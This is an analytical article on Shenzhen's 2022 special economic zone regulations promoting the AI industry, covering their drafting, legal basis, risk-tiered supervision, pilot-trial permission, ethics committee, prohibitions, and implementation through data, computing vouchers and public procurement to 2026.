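# Shenzhen's 2022 Regulations on Promoting the Artificial Intelligence Industry

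## How the law was drafted and passed, 2020 to 2022

The Regulations on Promoting the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the Shenzhen Special Economic Zone are China's first local law devoted to artificial intelligence (AI). Shenzhen's legislature adopted them on 30 August 2022, and they took effect on 1 November 2022. Most of the 73 articles commit the city to helping AI companies and researchers with funding, land, public data, computing power and public-sector customers. One chapter covers governance, including supervision by level of risk and a municipal ethics committee.

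Shenzhen, in Guangdong Province next to Hong Kong, is home to Huawei, Tencent, the telecoms maker ZTE and the drone maker DJI. In 2022 it had more than 1,300 AI-related firms, according to a local industry association cited in the South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen aims to be China's artificial intelligence hub*. Shenzhen Daily's *Sets of regulations take effect* (2022) reported that only one other place in China had more.

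### A city law that can adapt national law

In special economic zones, the central government lets localities try reforms ahead of the rest of the country. Some zones, including Shenzhen, also have wider power to make law, so Shenzhen's legislature can pass two kinds of local law. The Shenzhen Municipal Government's *深圳市人民政府立法工作规程（试行）*, a consultation draft of its rules on law-making, sets out the difference. An ordinary city regulation needs approval from Guangdong's provincial legislature. The Regulations are a special economic zone regulation, which rests instead on a grant of power from the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature.

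The National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国立法法* (2000), the Legislation Law, gives zone regulations much more freedom than ordinary city regulations. Under the 2015 version, in force when Shenzhen acted, an ordinary city regulation may not conflict with national laws, provincial regulations or the administrative regulations that the State Council, China's cabinet, issues. New ones may cover only matters such as urban construction and management, environmental protection and historic culture. A law to promote an industry fits that list poorly. Zone regulations are not limited to those matters, and they may adapt national rules to local needs. Where a zone regulation does so within its grant of power, Article 90 gives the adapted rule priority inside the zone.

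The zone regulation still ranks below national law, and Beijing keeps several controls over it. If it conflicts with a national law and it is unclear which applies, the national Standing Committee decides. The body that granted the city the power to make zone regulations can annul any that exceed the grant or defeat its purpose, and can withdraw the power. The city must file each zone regulation and explain whatever it has adapted. Only national laws can govern crimes and punishments, the basic civil system and several other matters.

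How far zone regulations may adapt existing law depends on the phrase "basic principles". Under Shenzhen's draft rules, zone regulations must follow the constitution and the basic principles of laws and administrative regulations, while ordinary regulations must comply with the provisions themselves. *經濟特區立法中的港澳元素及其法治價值*, by the legal scholar 盧 (Lu Banggui), describes this as a power to depart from some provisions of existing law within the limits of its basic principles.

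Article 1 of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022) gives the law's legal basis as 根据有关法律、行政法规的基本原则, "according to the basic principles of relevant laws and administrative regulations". The translation published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, as the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022) omits "basic principles". Its Article 1 reads "in accordance with relevant laws and administrative regulations", which makes the text look like an ordinary local law. The official English version of a sister law from the same sitting, the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Digital Economy Industry* (2022), keeps the phrase. Shanghai is not a special economic zone,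 and Article 1 of its AI law, the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022), does not contain the phrase even in Chinese.

It is less clear that Shenzhen used the power to depart from existing law. The official interpretation of the Regulations, which CSET translated along with them, identifies no national provision that the city set aside, and there was little to set aside because no national AI law existed. The zone power probably mattered more because it let the city legislate on this subject at all, and do so without asking the province for approval.

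### The mandate from Beijing

In 2017, before Shenzhen had written any AI legislation, the State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which proposed laws, regulations and ethical norms to promote the technology. In October 2020, the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a reform plan for 2020 to 2025 that instructed Shenzhen to legislate on AI. The State Council described the plan as giving Shenzhen greater autonomy in important areas of reform.

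The plan came with a list of 40 authorised matters, the *深圳建设中国特色社会主义先行示范区综合改革试点首批授权事项清单*, from the General Offices of the CPC Central Committee and the State Council. Item 21 gives the city more room to legislate and the right to experiment in seven fields. AI is listed first, followed by driverless vehicles, big data, biomedicine, healthcare, information services and personal bankruptcy. The item appears under "business environment", alongside reforms of insolvency and intellectual property, rather than under science and technology.

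Item 21 reads more like political backing than a new legal power. Its title calls for Shenzhen to make full use of the zone legislation power it already had. Unlike the list's item on idle industrial land, it is not expressly conditional on authorisation from the national Standing Committee.

The official interpretation describes two of its three reasons for legislating as follows. Under this mandate, Shenzhen had to carry out national strategy and show what local legislation could do in an emerging field. The city also had companies, talent and many places to apply AI, and the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress wanted to use them to build a world-leading AI industry by strengthening basic research, infrastructure and the commercialization of research.

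The remaining reason was governance. AI had raised problems of security, privacy and fairness. China had rules on data and privacy, and a national expert committee issued a set of ethical norms in 2021, but there was no dedicated national legislation for the AI industry. Shenzhen proposed to regulate its own industry and, by doing so, to be the first to work out a Chinese approach to governing AI. The interpretation describes the intended balance as "comprehensive promotion and reasonable and necessary regulation", and the final text has more articles on promotion than on regulation.

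### From draft to adoption

Officials submitted the 2021 draft to the city's legislature on 28 June 2021. According to *Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), a China Briefing report from the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, the draft was one of Shenzhen's 222 key tasks for the year. It was also a key legislative project, alongside a law for the cell and gene industry.

China Briefing wrote of the draft that because Shenzhen led in AI, its policies might influence standards in the rest of China. The South China Morning Post's report, which The Star ran in Malaysia as *Shenzhen, China's Silicon Valley, plans to turbocharge local AI development*, led with faster commercialisation of AI products and better access to public data. It also highlighted healthcare, where the draft encouraged hospitals to simplify their reviews of pilot AI products. Both outlets relied on an official summary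 because the legislature had not yet released the full text.

The full draft came out on 14 July, and the public had until 30 July to comment (China Justice Observer, *Shenzhen to Issue China's First Local Regulations on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). That is seventeen days, counting both dates. The Legislation Law usually requires at least thirty days for bills before the national Standing Committee, but it leaves local congresses to set their own procedures.

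The legislature adopted the regulations thirteen months later. Its reasons for changing the draft are hard to reconstruct. At the time, the Legislation Law required publication of a finished local regulation, but not of the explanation of the draft or the report on deliberations. A 2023 amendment added both. The official interpretation covers the final clauses but does not compare them with the draft.

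The South China Morning Post reported that legislators had deleted a fast-track review system for testing medical AI, and that the final text "simply encourages" hospitals to adopt AI tools. But Article 46 does more than that. It keeps a more modest way of saving time by encouraging hospitals to recognise one another's ethics reviews of clinical trials for registered medical devices, so that trials of AI devices run more efficiently. It also allows the use of inspection reports from nationally recognised third-party laboratories.

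The procurement provisions also seem to have changed. According to China Briefing's summary, the draft required government bodies to give leading AI firms priority in grants and purchasing. No article of the final text gives these firms priority in purchasing, and Article 48 requires the city to keep its industrial policies in line with international trade norms and fair competition. Trade concerns may have prompted the change, but this is a guess.

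The Standing Committee of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress, the body that handles most of the city's legislation between full sessions, adopted the Regulations at its eleventh meeting on 30 August 2022. It promulgated them on 5 September as Announcement No. 64 and posted them online on 9 September. They took effect on 1 November, along with the digital economy law and a law on foreign investment.

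### Structure, definitions and the lead department

The final text has seven chapters. The four that support industry hold 50 of the 73 articles.

| Chapter | Articles | Number of articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. General provisions | 1–12 | 12 |
| 2. Basic research and technology development | 13–25 | 13 |
| 3. Industrial infrastructure | 26–36 | 11 |
| 4. Expansion of application scenarios | 37–46 | 10 |
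| 5. Promotion and assurance | 47–62 | 16 |
| 6. Governance principles and measures | 63–72 | 10 |
| 7. Supplementary provisions | 73 | 1 |

Article 2 defines AI as the simulation, extension or expansion of human intelligence, using computers or computer-controlled equipment, by methods such as sensing the environment, acquiring knowledge and reasoning by deduction. The draft definition, in China Justice Observer's rendering, also covered the theories, methods and technologies for achieving that simulation, and it mentioned the analysis of external data. The final definition is shorter but still very broad. It specifies no technique, such as machine learning, and sets no threshold of autonomy or capability, so on its own it barely distinguishes AI from other sophisticated software.

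Article 3 defines the AI industry in two layers. The core consists of research, development and production of AI hardware and software, system applications and integration services. The second layer consists of related industries that grow through the use of AI in public services, social governance and the economy, which could include a large part of a modern city's business. According to the official interpretation, the legislature drew the boundary partly for statistical purposes.

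Companies and industry bodies had called the lack of reliable statistics an urgent problem. AI had no entry in the national classification of industries, and different regions counted AI firms and their output in different ways. Figures published in 2022 differed widely. The South China Morning Post cited an estimate by iiMedia Research that China's AI industry was worth 150 billion yuan and would pass 400 billion by 2025. In November 2022, Shenzhen Daily put the "core" industry at more than 400 billion yuan. Article 9 requires the city's statistics department and its industry bureau to create a statistical classification and catalogue for the AI industry, and to survey and monitor the industry.

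The Municipal Bureau of Industry and Information Technology is the lead department for AI under Article 6. It carries out and coordinates work to develop the industry and presses other departments to do their part. Eighteen of those departments, from public security to health, have duties within their own fields, as does the city's cyberspace administration. The bureau also writes the AI industry development plan, which the city government must approve, and reports publicly each year on how the previous year's plan went. Its other jobs include publishing lists of tasks for which AI suppliers can offer solutions. Although it is responsible for growing the industry, it also runs the day-to-day work of the ethics committee.

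The official interpretation calls the Regulations China's first special legislation for the AI industry, which is accurate if "special" means a single local law devoted to the industry as a whole. Shenzhen had already legislated on parts of the subject. Its data regulation of July 2021 brought user profiling and algorithmic price discrimination into law, as the legal magazine ALB reported at the time. A separate law on smart connected cars took effect on 1 August 2022, and TMTPost's *Shenzhen Passes Law to Allow Autonomous Cars on City Roads* described it as a national first too. The Regulations were first only by date of adoption. The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress passed its AI industry law later, on 22 September 2022, but that law took effect on 1 October, a month before Shenzhen's.

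## Risk levels, product trials and ethics oversight in the text in force from November 2022

Most of the governance rules are in chapter 6 of the Regulations. Two earlier articles also contain governance rules, Article 10 on how city departments supervise the industry and Article 44 on product trials. There are two English translations, one from CSET and one in AGORA's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), part of an online archive of AI laws. Both contain errors in these clauses, some of which change what the law requires.

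### Supervision by level of risk

Article 10 requires city departments to supervise the AI industry in an "inclusive and prudent" way, on the principle of encouraging innovation. Chinese officials use the phrase to mean giving new kinds of business room to develop while guarding against serious harm. The 2021 draft had almost the same wording, according to China Justice Observer. Departments must also write rules suited to new AI technologies and business models, and use graded and categorised supervision, in which the rules vary with an application's risk level, setting and reach.

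Under Article 66, high-risk applications need an assessment beforehand and "risk warning", while medium- and low-risk applications need disclosure beforehand and tracking afterwards. The distinction between medium and low risk matters only for product trials, which Article 44 reserves for low-risk products.

The regulations do not define the risk levels or give an example of a high-risk application. Article 66 leaves the detailed measures to the city government and sets no deadline. It does not specify who carries out the assessment, who receives the disclosure or what a risk warning should contain.

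Even the timing is unclear, because the Chinese term, 事前, means only "beforehand". AGORA's "pre-process evaluation" makes it sound like a stage in an established procedure. Peter Schildkraut, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, and Hazel Zhang, who used to work there, wrote in *What To Know About China's New AI Regulations* (2023) that high-risk products would apparently need a compliance review before going on the market. Another reading fits the wording at least as well. Article 66 covers AI "applications" (应用), while Article 44 covers "products and services", so an assessment might be due each time someone puts a product to a new use. The same image-recognition system could then be low-risk for sorting fruit and high-risk for reading X-rays.

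Schildkraut and Zhang described the Shenzhen and Shanghai laws as frameworks that left many details for the two city governments to settle later. They expected non-binding national guidance on AI ethics to influence those details. The South China Morning Post also reported that Shenzhen's government planned to define the three levels. Until it did, a company could not work out from the Regulations which model applied to its product.

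The official interpretation defends this approach as leaving "sufficient flexibility and space for industrial development" while holding to a "bottom line" on risk. A list of high-risk uses written in the summer of 2022 would soon have needed revision, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, a month after the Regulations took effect. A city government can also amend its own measures more easily than a legislature can amend a law. These are good reasons to leave the list to the city government, but they do not explain why the Regulations set no deadline and no interim rule.

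### The risks that companies must assess

Article 63 lists eight principles for governing AI, including fairness, respect for privacy, "security and controllability" and "agile governance". The official interpretation calls them internationally recognised. Their immediate source is a Chinese national expert committee, which published the same eight in June 2019, as the legal scholars Shen and Liu explain in *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI*. Article 64 adds that government rules, industry self-regulation, companies' own controls and public scrutiny should all play a part.

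Shen and Liu noted that the 2021 draft had a special chapter of rules for responsible AI despite the word "promotion" in its name. The draft listed five ethical risks that companies had to look for, which made it more specific than the final text. DataGuidance's *Shenzhen* (2021), a report from a privacy-law research service, lists the five risks in English. Four of them closely match a draft guideline that China's information security standards committee issued in November 2020.

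| National draft guideline, November 2020 | Shenzhen's draft, July 2021 |
| --- | --- |
| AI goes beyond what its developers planned, understand and can control | AI's behaviour or influence goes beyond the planned, understood and controllable range |
| Abuse or misuse harms social values | Unreasonable use, including abuse and misuse |
| Damage to basic rights, the person, privacy or property | Infringement of citizens' basic rights, including personal, property and privacy rights |
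| Discrimination against particular groups | Unfair judgments about particular groups |
| Unclear responsibility among the parties involved | Harm to social trust and social values |

The draft also required organisations to create posts for ethical risk or hire professional bodies to carry out the assessments, according to DataGuidance's *China*, a round-up of regional laws.

The final text keeps the draft's duty to assess but drops both the list and the staffing requirement. Under Article 72, anyone who researches or applies AI, at any level of risk, must review its possible harm to national interests, public security, commercial order, and individual rights and interests. Article 69 still requires AI companies to include ethics norms in their professional codes and cover ethical risks in staff training, as the draft did.

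Loss of control is the most significant omission. The draft required companies to consider whether an AI system might behave in ways its makers had not planned or could not control. The final text keeps controllability only as a general principle. Companies could still consider loss of control under one of the four headings in Article 72, but they are not required to.

The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' Chinese text requires organisations to review the possible harms of their products against ethical and security norms. CSET's translation obscures this duty by requiring them to "review ethical and security norms", which suggests that they must check the norms themselves.

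### Trials of low-risk products

Article 44 attracted the most attention when the regulations were adopted. It allows pilot trials through tests, experiments or limited use. Shenzhen Daily mentioned the trials in both the headline and the first sentence of *Legislation allows city to pilot AI products and services* (2022). The permission is narrower than the coverage suggested, because a product has to meet several conditions at once.

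The product must be low-risk. Whether a product counts as low-risk depends on measures that Article 66 requires the city government to write. Without them, companies and officials have no firm basis for deciding which products qualify.

There must also be no national or local standard for the product. CSET's version mistranslates this as products "that have not yet formulated" such standards, when the authorities are the ones who have not written them. Article 8 also mentions industry standards and "group" standards, which associations write. Article 44 leaves it unclear whether either kind would rule out a trial.

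The product must also meet an advanced international product standard or specification. The article does not name any such standard or a body to confirm that a product meets it. This condition excludes inventions so new that nobody has written a standard for them, which are among the products that might seem to need trials most. The clause works best for technologies where international standard-setters are ahead of China's.

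Finally, Article 44 excludes whole fields that involve national security, the public interest or citizens' personal safety, so even a harmless product in one of them is ineligible. "Public interest" is especially broad and could cover schools, transport and many government services, where other articles encourage the use of AI. Neither Shenzhen Daily nor the South China Morning Post mentioned these exclusions. Schildkraut and Zhang did, but they described them as a requirement that the product itself raise no such concerns, which is less strict than the Chinese text.

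It is unclear how much a company gains from the permission. Shen and Liu explain that technical standards in China are voluntary in principle, with mandatory ones only for purposes such as health and safety. When they wrote, China had no mandatory standards for AI governance, so the lack of a standard would not usually make an AI product illegal. The official interpretation describes Article 44 as an innovation in "product access". Its main effect was probably to assure officials and buyers that they need not reject a product just because no standard existed.

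Article 44 does not waive any other law, including those on licensing, data protection and liability for harm, and it names no national provision that it replaces. Article 12 makes compliance with laws and ethics norms a condition of promoting AI products. Many countries run regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator supervises a trial and may relax specific rules for a limited time. Unlike these schemes, Article 44 names no authority to approve or monitor trials, and it sets no limit on their length or number of users. Schildkraut and Zhang wrote in April 2023 that the details of the process had yet to be developed.

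The draft seems to have gone further than the final text. In June 2021, DataGuidance's *Shenzhen* (2021) reported that the draft shortened the approval process for AI products entering the market. No article of the final text does this for AI products in general. China Briefing also reported that the draft would let healthcare institutions test low-risk AI in a limited way. Article 44 of the final text probably doesn't cover most clinical uses, because of its exclusion for personal safety.

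### The ethics committee and the bureau that runs it

Article 65 requires the city government to set up a municipal AI ethics committee. The committee writes AI ethics norms and manages how others draw up and apply such norms. It studies how data and algorithms affect information rights, social ethics and employment. It publishes practical guides, white papers and examples of good company practice. It also assesses and supervises compliance with the norms by the city's AI companies.

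The translations differ on the first of these duties. In CSET's version, the committee will "research the formulation of" norms, which sounds like preparatory study. The Chinese, 研究制定, means to study and draw up, so AGORA's "analyze and formulate" is closer. CSET also translates one term, 伦理安全规范, as both "ethical and security norms" and "ethical and safety norms", so English readers may think there are two sets of norms.

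The committee must supervise companies, but Article 65 gives it no power to demand documents, stop a product or impose a fine. The article also has no rules on who sits on the committee, how members are chosen or whether its findings become public.

The text gives grounds for objecting to the industry bureau's double role of growing the industry and running the committee's office, though neither the press coverage nor Schildkraut and Zhang treated it as a problem. Under Article 61, the bureau also publicises the industry's achievements and guides public opinion. The officials who prepare an assessment of a company may therefore work for the department that wants the company to expand. They could delay an awkward case or keep it off the agenda without breaking any rule.

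One reply is that the city government sets up the committee and Article 65 assigns the duties to it, while the bureau only does the committee's daily work. Another is that the bureau knows the companies and the technology better than most departments do. The authorities that enforce privacy and consumer law also remain responsible for serious breaches of those laws, whatever the committee does.

These points narrow the objection, but it still holds where conduct breaches an ethics norm without breaking any other law. The committee matters most in those cases, and no other authority has a clear reason to step in. The official argument for flexibility may justify broad norms that the city can revise, but it does little to answer the objection, because the norms would be just as flexible if another department ran the office. Rules on membership or on publishing assessments would have reduced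 the conflict with little burden on the industry.

### Social experiments, complaints and explanations

Article 67 requires the city's science and technology department to organise "social experiments" on AI. These are studies of how the spread of AI affects people's behaviour, incomes and state of mind, as well as employment and fairness in society. The department must collect data continuously. CSET's translation describes the study of people's behaviour and incomes without mentioning AI as the cause.

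The industry bureau and other departments must also monitor AI's development, study its effects on the economy and society, and adjust industrial policy in response. Article 67 does not connect this research to the risk levels. If a study found that a type of hiring software was keeping older workers from getting jobs, the article would support changing subsidies but would not require anyone to reclassify the software as high-risk.

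Under Article 70, the city encourages organisations and individuals to monitor AI research and use, and to report violations of laws or ethics norms. AGORA's version wrongly reads as encouraging them to "engage in AI research, application and supervision", which makes a clause about oversight partly about promotion. Reports go to the industry bureau or industry organisations, among others, which raises the same conflict of interest as in the ethics committee. The article sets no deadline for a reply and does not protect employees who report their employers.

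Article 71 covers algorithms used in public decision-making and in commercial fields that involve the public interest. Providers of AI products or services must explain these algorithms in a way that helps the public understand them. This duty is broader than the one in the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which, as Shen and Liu describe it, lets individuals ask for an explanation when an automated decision significantly affects them. Article 71 requires a public explanation even if no one asks for it and the algorithm uses no personal data, so it could apply to an algorithm that plans bus routes. But it gives no one a right to enforce the duty, and it lets the provider decide how much detail to give.

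### Prohibitions and penalties

Besides the duty to assess risk, Article 72 contains seven prohibitions. People and organisations that research or apply AI may not:

1. provide products or services that endanger national security or the public interest;
2. violate privacy or rights in personal information;
3. provide products or services that harm physical or mental health;
4. discriminate against users on grounds such as race, sex, nationality, ethnicity or religion;
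5. use algorithms to charge unfair prices or defraud consumers on the basis of their habits, preferences or ability to pay;
6. use deep synthesis, meaning AI-generated or AI-altered media, for prohibited acts;
7. break other relevant laws or ethics norms.

The sixth prohibition is circular, since it bans using deep synthesis only for acts already prohibited. Several others repeat national law. The Civil Code already protected privacy, and Shen and Liu point to existing rules on price discrimination in the E-Commerce Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Shanghai's list is similar, but it bans endangering users' personal or property safety instead of harming physical and mental health, according to Schildkraut and Zhang.

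Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* that local AI rules typically repeat existing provisions and promote regional industry without introducing new legal norms. Their example is Shanghai, but the description also fits most of Shenzhen's prohibitions. It fits Articles 66 and 71 less well, because the requirements to assess high-risk applications beforehand and to explain public algorithms are new, at least on paper.

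The Regulations set no penalties for breaching the new duties. Their only penalty clause, the last paragraph of Article 72, applies to breaches of the "preceding paragraph" (前款), which contains the seven prohibitions. It does not cover the duty to review and assess risks, which is in the paragraph before the prohibitions. It also does not cover Article 66's rules on assessment and disclosure or Article 71's duty to explain. A regulator could try to use the seventh prohibition, which bans other breaches of relevant laws, but the penalty would still have to come from outside the Regulations.

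The Regulations set no fines of their own, even for violating their prohibitions. They refer instead to the Civil Code and to laws on national security, personal information and consumer protection. A company that breached an ethics norm not covered by any of these laws would violate Article 72 but might face no penalty.

### An illustration: a shop's chatbot and a hospital's scan reader

Two hypothetical products illustrate how the clauses work together: a chatbot that answers customers' questions for an online shop, and a tool that marks possible tumours on hospital scans. The Regulations assign neither product a risk level, so the assumption here is that the city's measures would treat the chatbot as low-risk and the scan tool as high-risk.

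Article 66 would require disclosure before the chatbot was used and tracking afterwards. The shop might tell customers they were talking to software and record complaints, although the Regulations specify neither step. Article 44 would allow a trial if China had no national or local standard for such chatbots and this one met an advanced international standard. If a Chinese standard existed, Article 44 would not apply, but the shop could still launch the chatbot in the ordinary way.

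The shop would also have to assess possible harm to customers under Article 72, though the Regulations provide no penalty for skipping the assessment. If the chatbot quoted higher prices to customers whose shopping habits suggested they would pay more, the shop would breach the fifth prohibition and could face penalties under consumer law.

For the scan reader, Article 66 would require an assessment beforehand and some form of risk warning. The text does not make clear whether the hospital, the manufacturer or a regulator should carry out the assessment. Article 44 would probably be unavailable because diagnosing cancer involves personal safety, even if the city had classed the tool as low-risk. National rules on medical devices would apply in any case, even though Article 46 encourages hospitals to use AI to process images.

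Article 72 would require a review of the tool's possible harm to patients, including any misuse of their data. If nobody carried out that review or the assessment under Article 66, and the tool then missed a tumour, the patient could seek compensation under the Civil Code, but the Regulations would add no penalty for skipping the checks.

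## Public data, computing power and demand for AI products, 2022 to 2026

Chapters 3 to 5 of the Regulations cover the data, computing power, money and customers that an AI company might want from a city. The verbs in the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' Chinese text show how firm each commitment is. 应当 ("shall") creates a duty, while 鼓励 ("encourage") and 探索 ("explore") leave officials free to do very little. This difference is harder to see in CSET's translation, which renders many of the weaker clauses as "we shall encourage" or "we shall explore".

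| Subject | What the city must do | What it only encourages or explores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public data (Articles 29–32) | Build a data system for AI, common standards, an open platform and a sharing directory | Products that companies develop from open data |
| Computing power (26–28, 34) | Plan infrastructure, solve problems with power and land, improve the evaluation of data centres | New computing centres, and wider access to existing ones |
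| Testing (36) | Promote platforms that test and certify AI | – |
| Demand (38, 43) | Use AI products first, and regularly publish lists of tasks for suppliers | A market mechanism to match buyers with suppliers |
| Hospitals and insurance (46, 56) | – | Hospitals' use of AI, and specialised insurance |
| Reporting (62) | Publish a yearly progress report by the end of June | – |

Even the duties are loosely defined, since only Article 62 has a deadline and none of these clauses sets an amount of data, computing power or money.

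### Public data and de-identification

Articles 29 to 31 divide responsibility for public data among several departments. The data management department builds a "resource system" of public data for the AI industry. The market regulator leads work on common standards, so that data from different bodies can be used together. The city government builds the open platform, draws up a directory and rules for sharing data for AI uses, and opens the data by category and grade. The Regulations do not define the grades, but such a system might open bus timetables to everyone while keeping patient records closed.

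Shenzhen already had a data regulation, in effect since January 2022, whose stated aims included the opening and free flow of data (China Justice Observer, *Data Regulation of the Shenzhen Special Economic Zone*, 2021). The main addition in Article 31 of the AI regulations was a directory specifically for AI.

In his February 2026 report to the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress, Mayor Qin Weizhong listed 2.86 billion open public-data records among the results for 2025. He did not make clear whether this was a running total or one year's addition. A count of records is also a poor guide to usefulness, since one traffic sensor can produce millions. The work in Articles 29 and 30 was unfinished more than three years after the Regulations took effect, as the city's plans for 2026 still included giving each data item a single source and standard and building high-quality datasets for AI.

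Article 33 requires companies and individuals in AI research or application to de-identify (去标识化) lawfully obtained personal data before passing it to others, unless other laws provide otherwise. CSET's translation says "anonymize", which has a different meaning in Chinese law. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, de-identified data can identify a person only with the help of additional information, while anonymised data (匿名化) cannot identify anyone and the process cannot be reversed.

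The difference between anonymised and de-identified data decides whether privacy law still applies. Suzhou's 2022 data regulation, made under the national privacy law, excludes anonymised data from its definition of personal data, but not de-identified data. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes, keeps the key and sends the records to an AI developer. The hospital has done what Article 33 requires, but the records are still personal data, and the national rules on consent and security still apply. A reader of the English text might wrongly think that the developer is free of those rules and that Article 33 requires irreversible processing, which is harder to achieve and can make data less useful for training.

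### Computing power

Article 26 requires the city government to plan networks, data centres, computing systems and development platforms, with the market as the main builder and operator. Article 27 requires the government to resolve problems with electricity, land, permits and access to sites. Article 28 requires the industry bureau to improve its evaluation of data centres and to build energy-efficient ones for AI.

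Article 34 encourages companies, universities and others to use the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen and Peng Cheng Cloud Brain, an AI computing system at the city's Peng Cheng Laboratory. It also encourages them to open up computing resources and to build new centres and open-source platforms. It does not give companies a right to computing time at either facility or set a price for it.

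Shenzhen's supercomputing centre switched on its second phase in 2025, and by July 2026 the machine had topped the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to *Over 120 Shenzhen AI firms showcase strength at WAIC* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. Cloud Brain III, the successor to the system that Article 34 was meant to cover, was still under construction.

Both projects also appear in the industry bureau's March 2025 action plan for 2025 and 2026, which classes them as major national strategic projects. The technology news site Laoyaoba republished the plan in full. Beijing's backing probably mattered more to the projects than encouragement in a city law.

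The plan's target for 2026 was more than 80 exaflops of AI computing power available in real time. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. In February 2026 the mayor put the city's total at 16.5 exaflops. The next day Zhu Yun, deputy director of the city's Development and Reform Commission, put it at 54.3 exaflops, according to *深圳去年人工智能核心产业营收约2200亿元* (罗, 2026). Zhu's figure included capacity still under construction, which may explain most of the gap.

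Neither figure reaches 80, but the target may also count machines outside Shenzhen. The plan includes fast links to computing centres in Shaoguan, in northern Guangdong, and Gui'an, in Guizhou Province. In July, 羊城晚报 reported that a 14-exaflop cluster of Chinese-made chips was fully running. It is unclear how much of that cluster the mayor's February total already included.

### Vouchers and funds

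The city also gives companies vouchers that pay part of the cost of renting computing power. In February 2025, officials promised to cover up to 60 percent of computing costs, with a limit of 10 million yuan per company, according to Xinhua's *China's tech hub Shenzhen to launch 10 bln yuan fund* (2025).

In its October 2025 guide, 深圳市科技创新局 (2025), the city's science and technology innovation bureau, normally limited support to 50 percent of a contract's value. Only companies less than a year old could get the maximum of 60 percent. An established company would therefore need contracts worth 20 million yuan to reach the 10 million yuan limit. Applicants also had to spend at least 500,000 yuan a year on renting computing power to train or run large models.

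The limit had still risen sharply since 2024. The bureau's guide for that year (深圳市科技创新局, *2024年度深圳市训力券申请指南*, 2024) set it at 3 million yuan a year for small and medium-sized companies and 2 million for larger ones. In 2025 the city issued a first batch of computing vouchers worth 200 million yuan, according to the development report submitted to the city's congress with the mayor's report.

At the same press conference in February 2025, officials announced a 10-billion-yuan fund for AI and robotics and said the city would raise 4.5 billion yuan in other support that year. 环球网's *深圳将发布人形机器人专项政策,企业最高可获得1000万元“训力券* (2025), a Chinese news report, makes clear that the second sum was city and district money for a range of subsidies, including vouchers for AI models and training data. Xinhua's wording suggests a narrower use, for computing costs.

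Many of these subsidies came from measures the industry bureau announced in December 2024. Shenzhen Daily's *City unveils new incentives to lead in AI industry* (2024) gives the yearly ceilings as 500 million yuan for developing and training models, 100 million for using them and 100 million for applying AI in key sectors. Fu's *500 million yuan training coupons, 100 million yuan model coupons* (2024) also lists 50 million for training data. Actual spending could be much lower than these ceilings.

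The December 2024 measures were to last two years, but the industry bureau's 2026 subsidy rules for implementing them run until June 2027. The rules subsidize up to 30 percent of the cost of buying AI model services, normally capped at 1 million yuan per company a year. They also offer awards of up to 1 million yuan for open-source AI software, which fits the aims of Article 34.

### Public bodies as first customers

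Article 38 requires state bodies, organisations with public functions, and public enterprises and institutions to take the lead in using AI. CSET's translation omits "public" before "enterprises", so it reads as if every company in Shenzhen had to adopt AI. The article sets no purchasing target.

Article 43 requires the industry bureau to invite solutions, attract suppliers from China and abroad, and publish lists of application scenarios, which show suppliers where the demand is. By February 2025 the city had issued four "City + AI" lists with nearly 200 uses, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen, a rising pioneer in AI* (2025). The mayor's report counted another 100 in 2025, the action plan's annual minimum. If the two counts do not overlap, the total is close to 300.

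The Shenzhen government's fourth list of "City + AI" application scenarios (*“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第四批）*) has 50 government tasks, each with a responsible public body and a telephone number for suppliers. The traffic police wanted AI to help handle calls and free a third of the officers who did that work. Longgang District wanted a system that could find a lost person in public video footage from a description of their age, sex and clothes.

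Most of the numbers in the list are goals, often without a starting point. One hospital project aims to reduce medical disputes by more than 90 percent, but its entry does not include the current number. The medical insurance bureau gave a starting figure, so its result could be checked later. It planned to reduce monthly queries to the city's helpline from about 18,000 to about 9,000.

Shenzhen Daily reported that an AI system in the city's courts had cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to less than five minutes and covered 95 percent of civil, commercial and administrative cases. The newspaper gave no error rate, which matters at least as much as speed when the document is a judgment.

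The lists resemble what Article 43 requires, but the division of work has changed. The action plan makes the data bureau, the police, the education bureau and other departments responsible for opening "City + AI" scenarios and leaves out the industry bureau. Many of the tasks involve policing, health or the courts, so Article 44's permission for pilot trials probably does not cover them.

### Hospitals, testing and insurance

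Article 46 encourages hospitals to use AI for decision support, medical imaging, data analysis and general assistance. Eight tasks in the fourth list concern healthcare, and most of them involve customer service, record-keeping or quality checks. One project aimed to halve the time doctors spend writing records, and another to catch at least 70 percent of common text errors in radiology reports. A dental hospital, however, wanted AI models to diagnose common and complex diseases and suggest treatment.

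Article 36 requires the city government to promote platforms that test AI products for function, security, reliability and ethical risk. The 2026 subsidy rules offer support for centres that evaluate and adapt AI. In 2025, Shenzhen and neighbouring Dongguan also won approval for a national base to try out AI applications for mobile devices. The centres and the base help companies develop products, but their descriptions do not mention ethical risk assessments.

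Article 56 says only that the city will explore insurance designed for AI products and services. The city's plan for 2026 included insurance for smart connected vehicles, a part of the market where accidents are easy to recognise and insurers have long experience. Insurance against bad advice from a chatbot, for example, is harder to price.

### Industry size and the effect of the law

According to 罗, Shenzhen's core AI industry had revenue of about 220 billion yuan in 2025, and the city had more than 2,600 AI companies above the size threshold used in official statistics. The action plan's targets for 2026 were more than 3,000 AI companies and average growth of over 20 percent a year.

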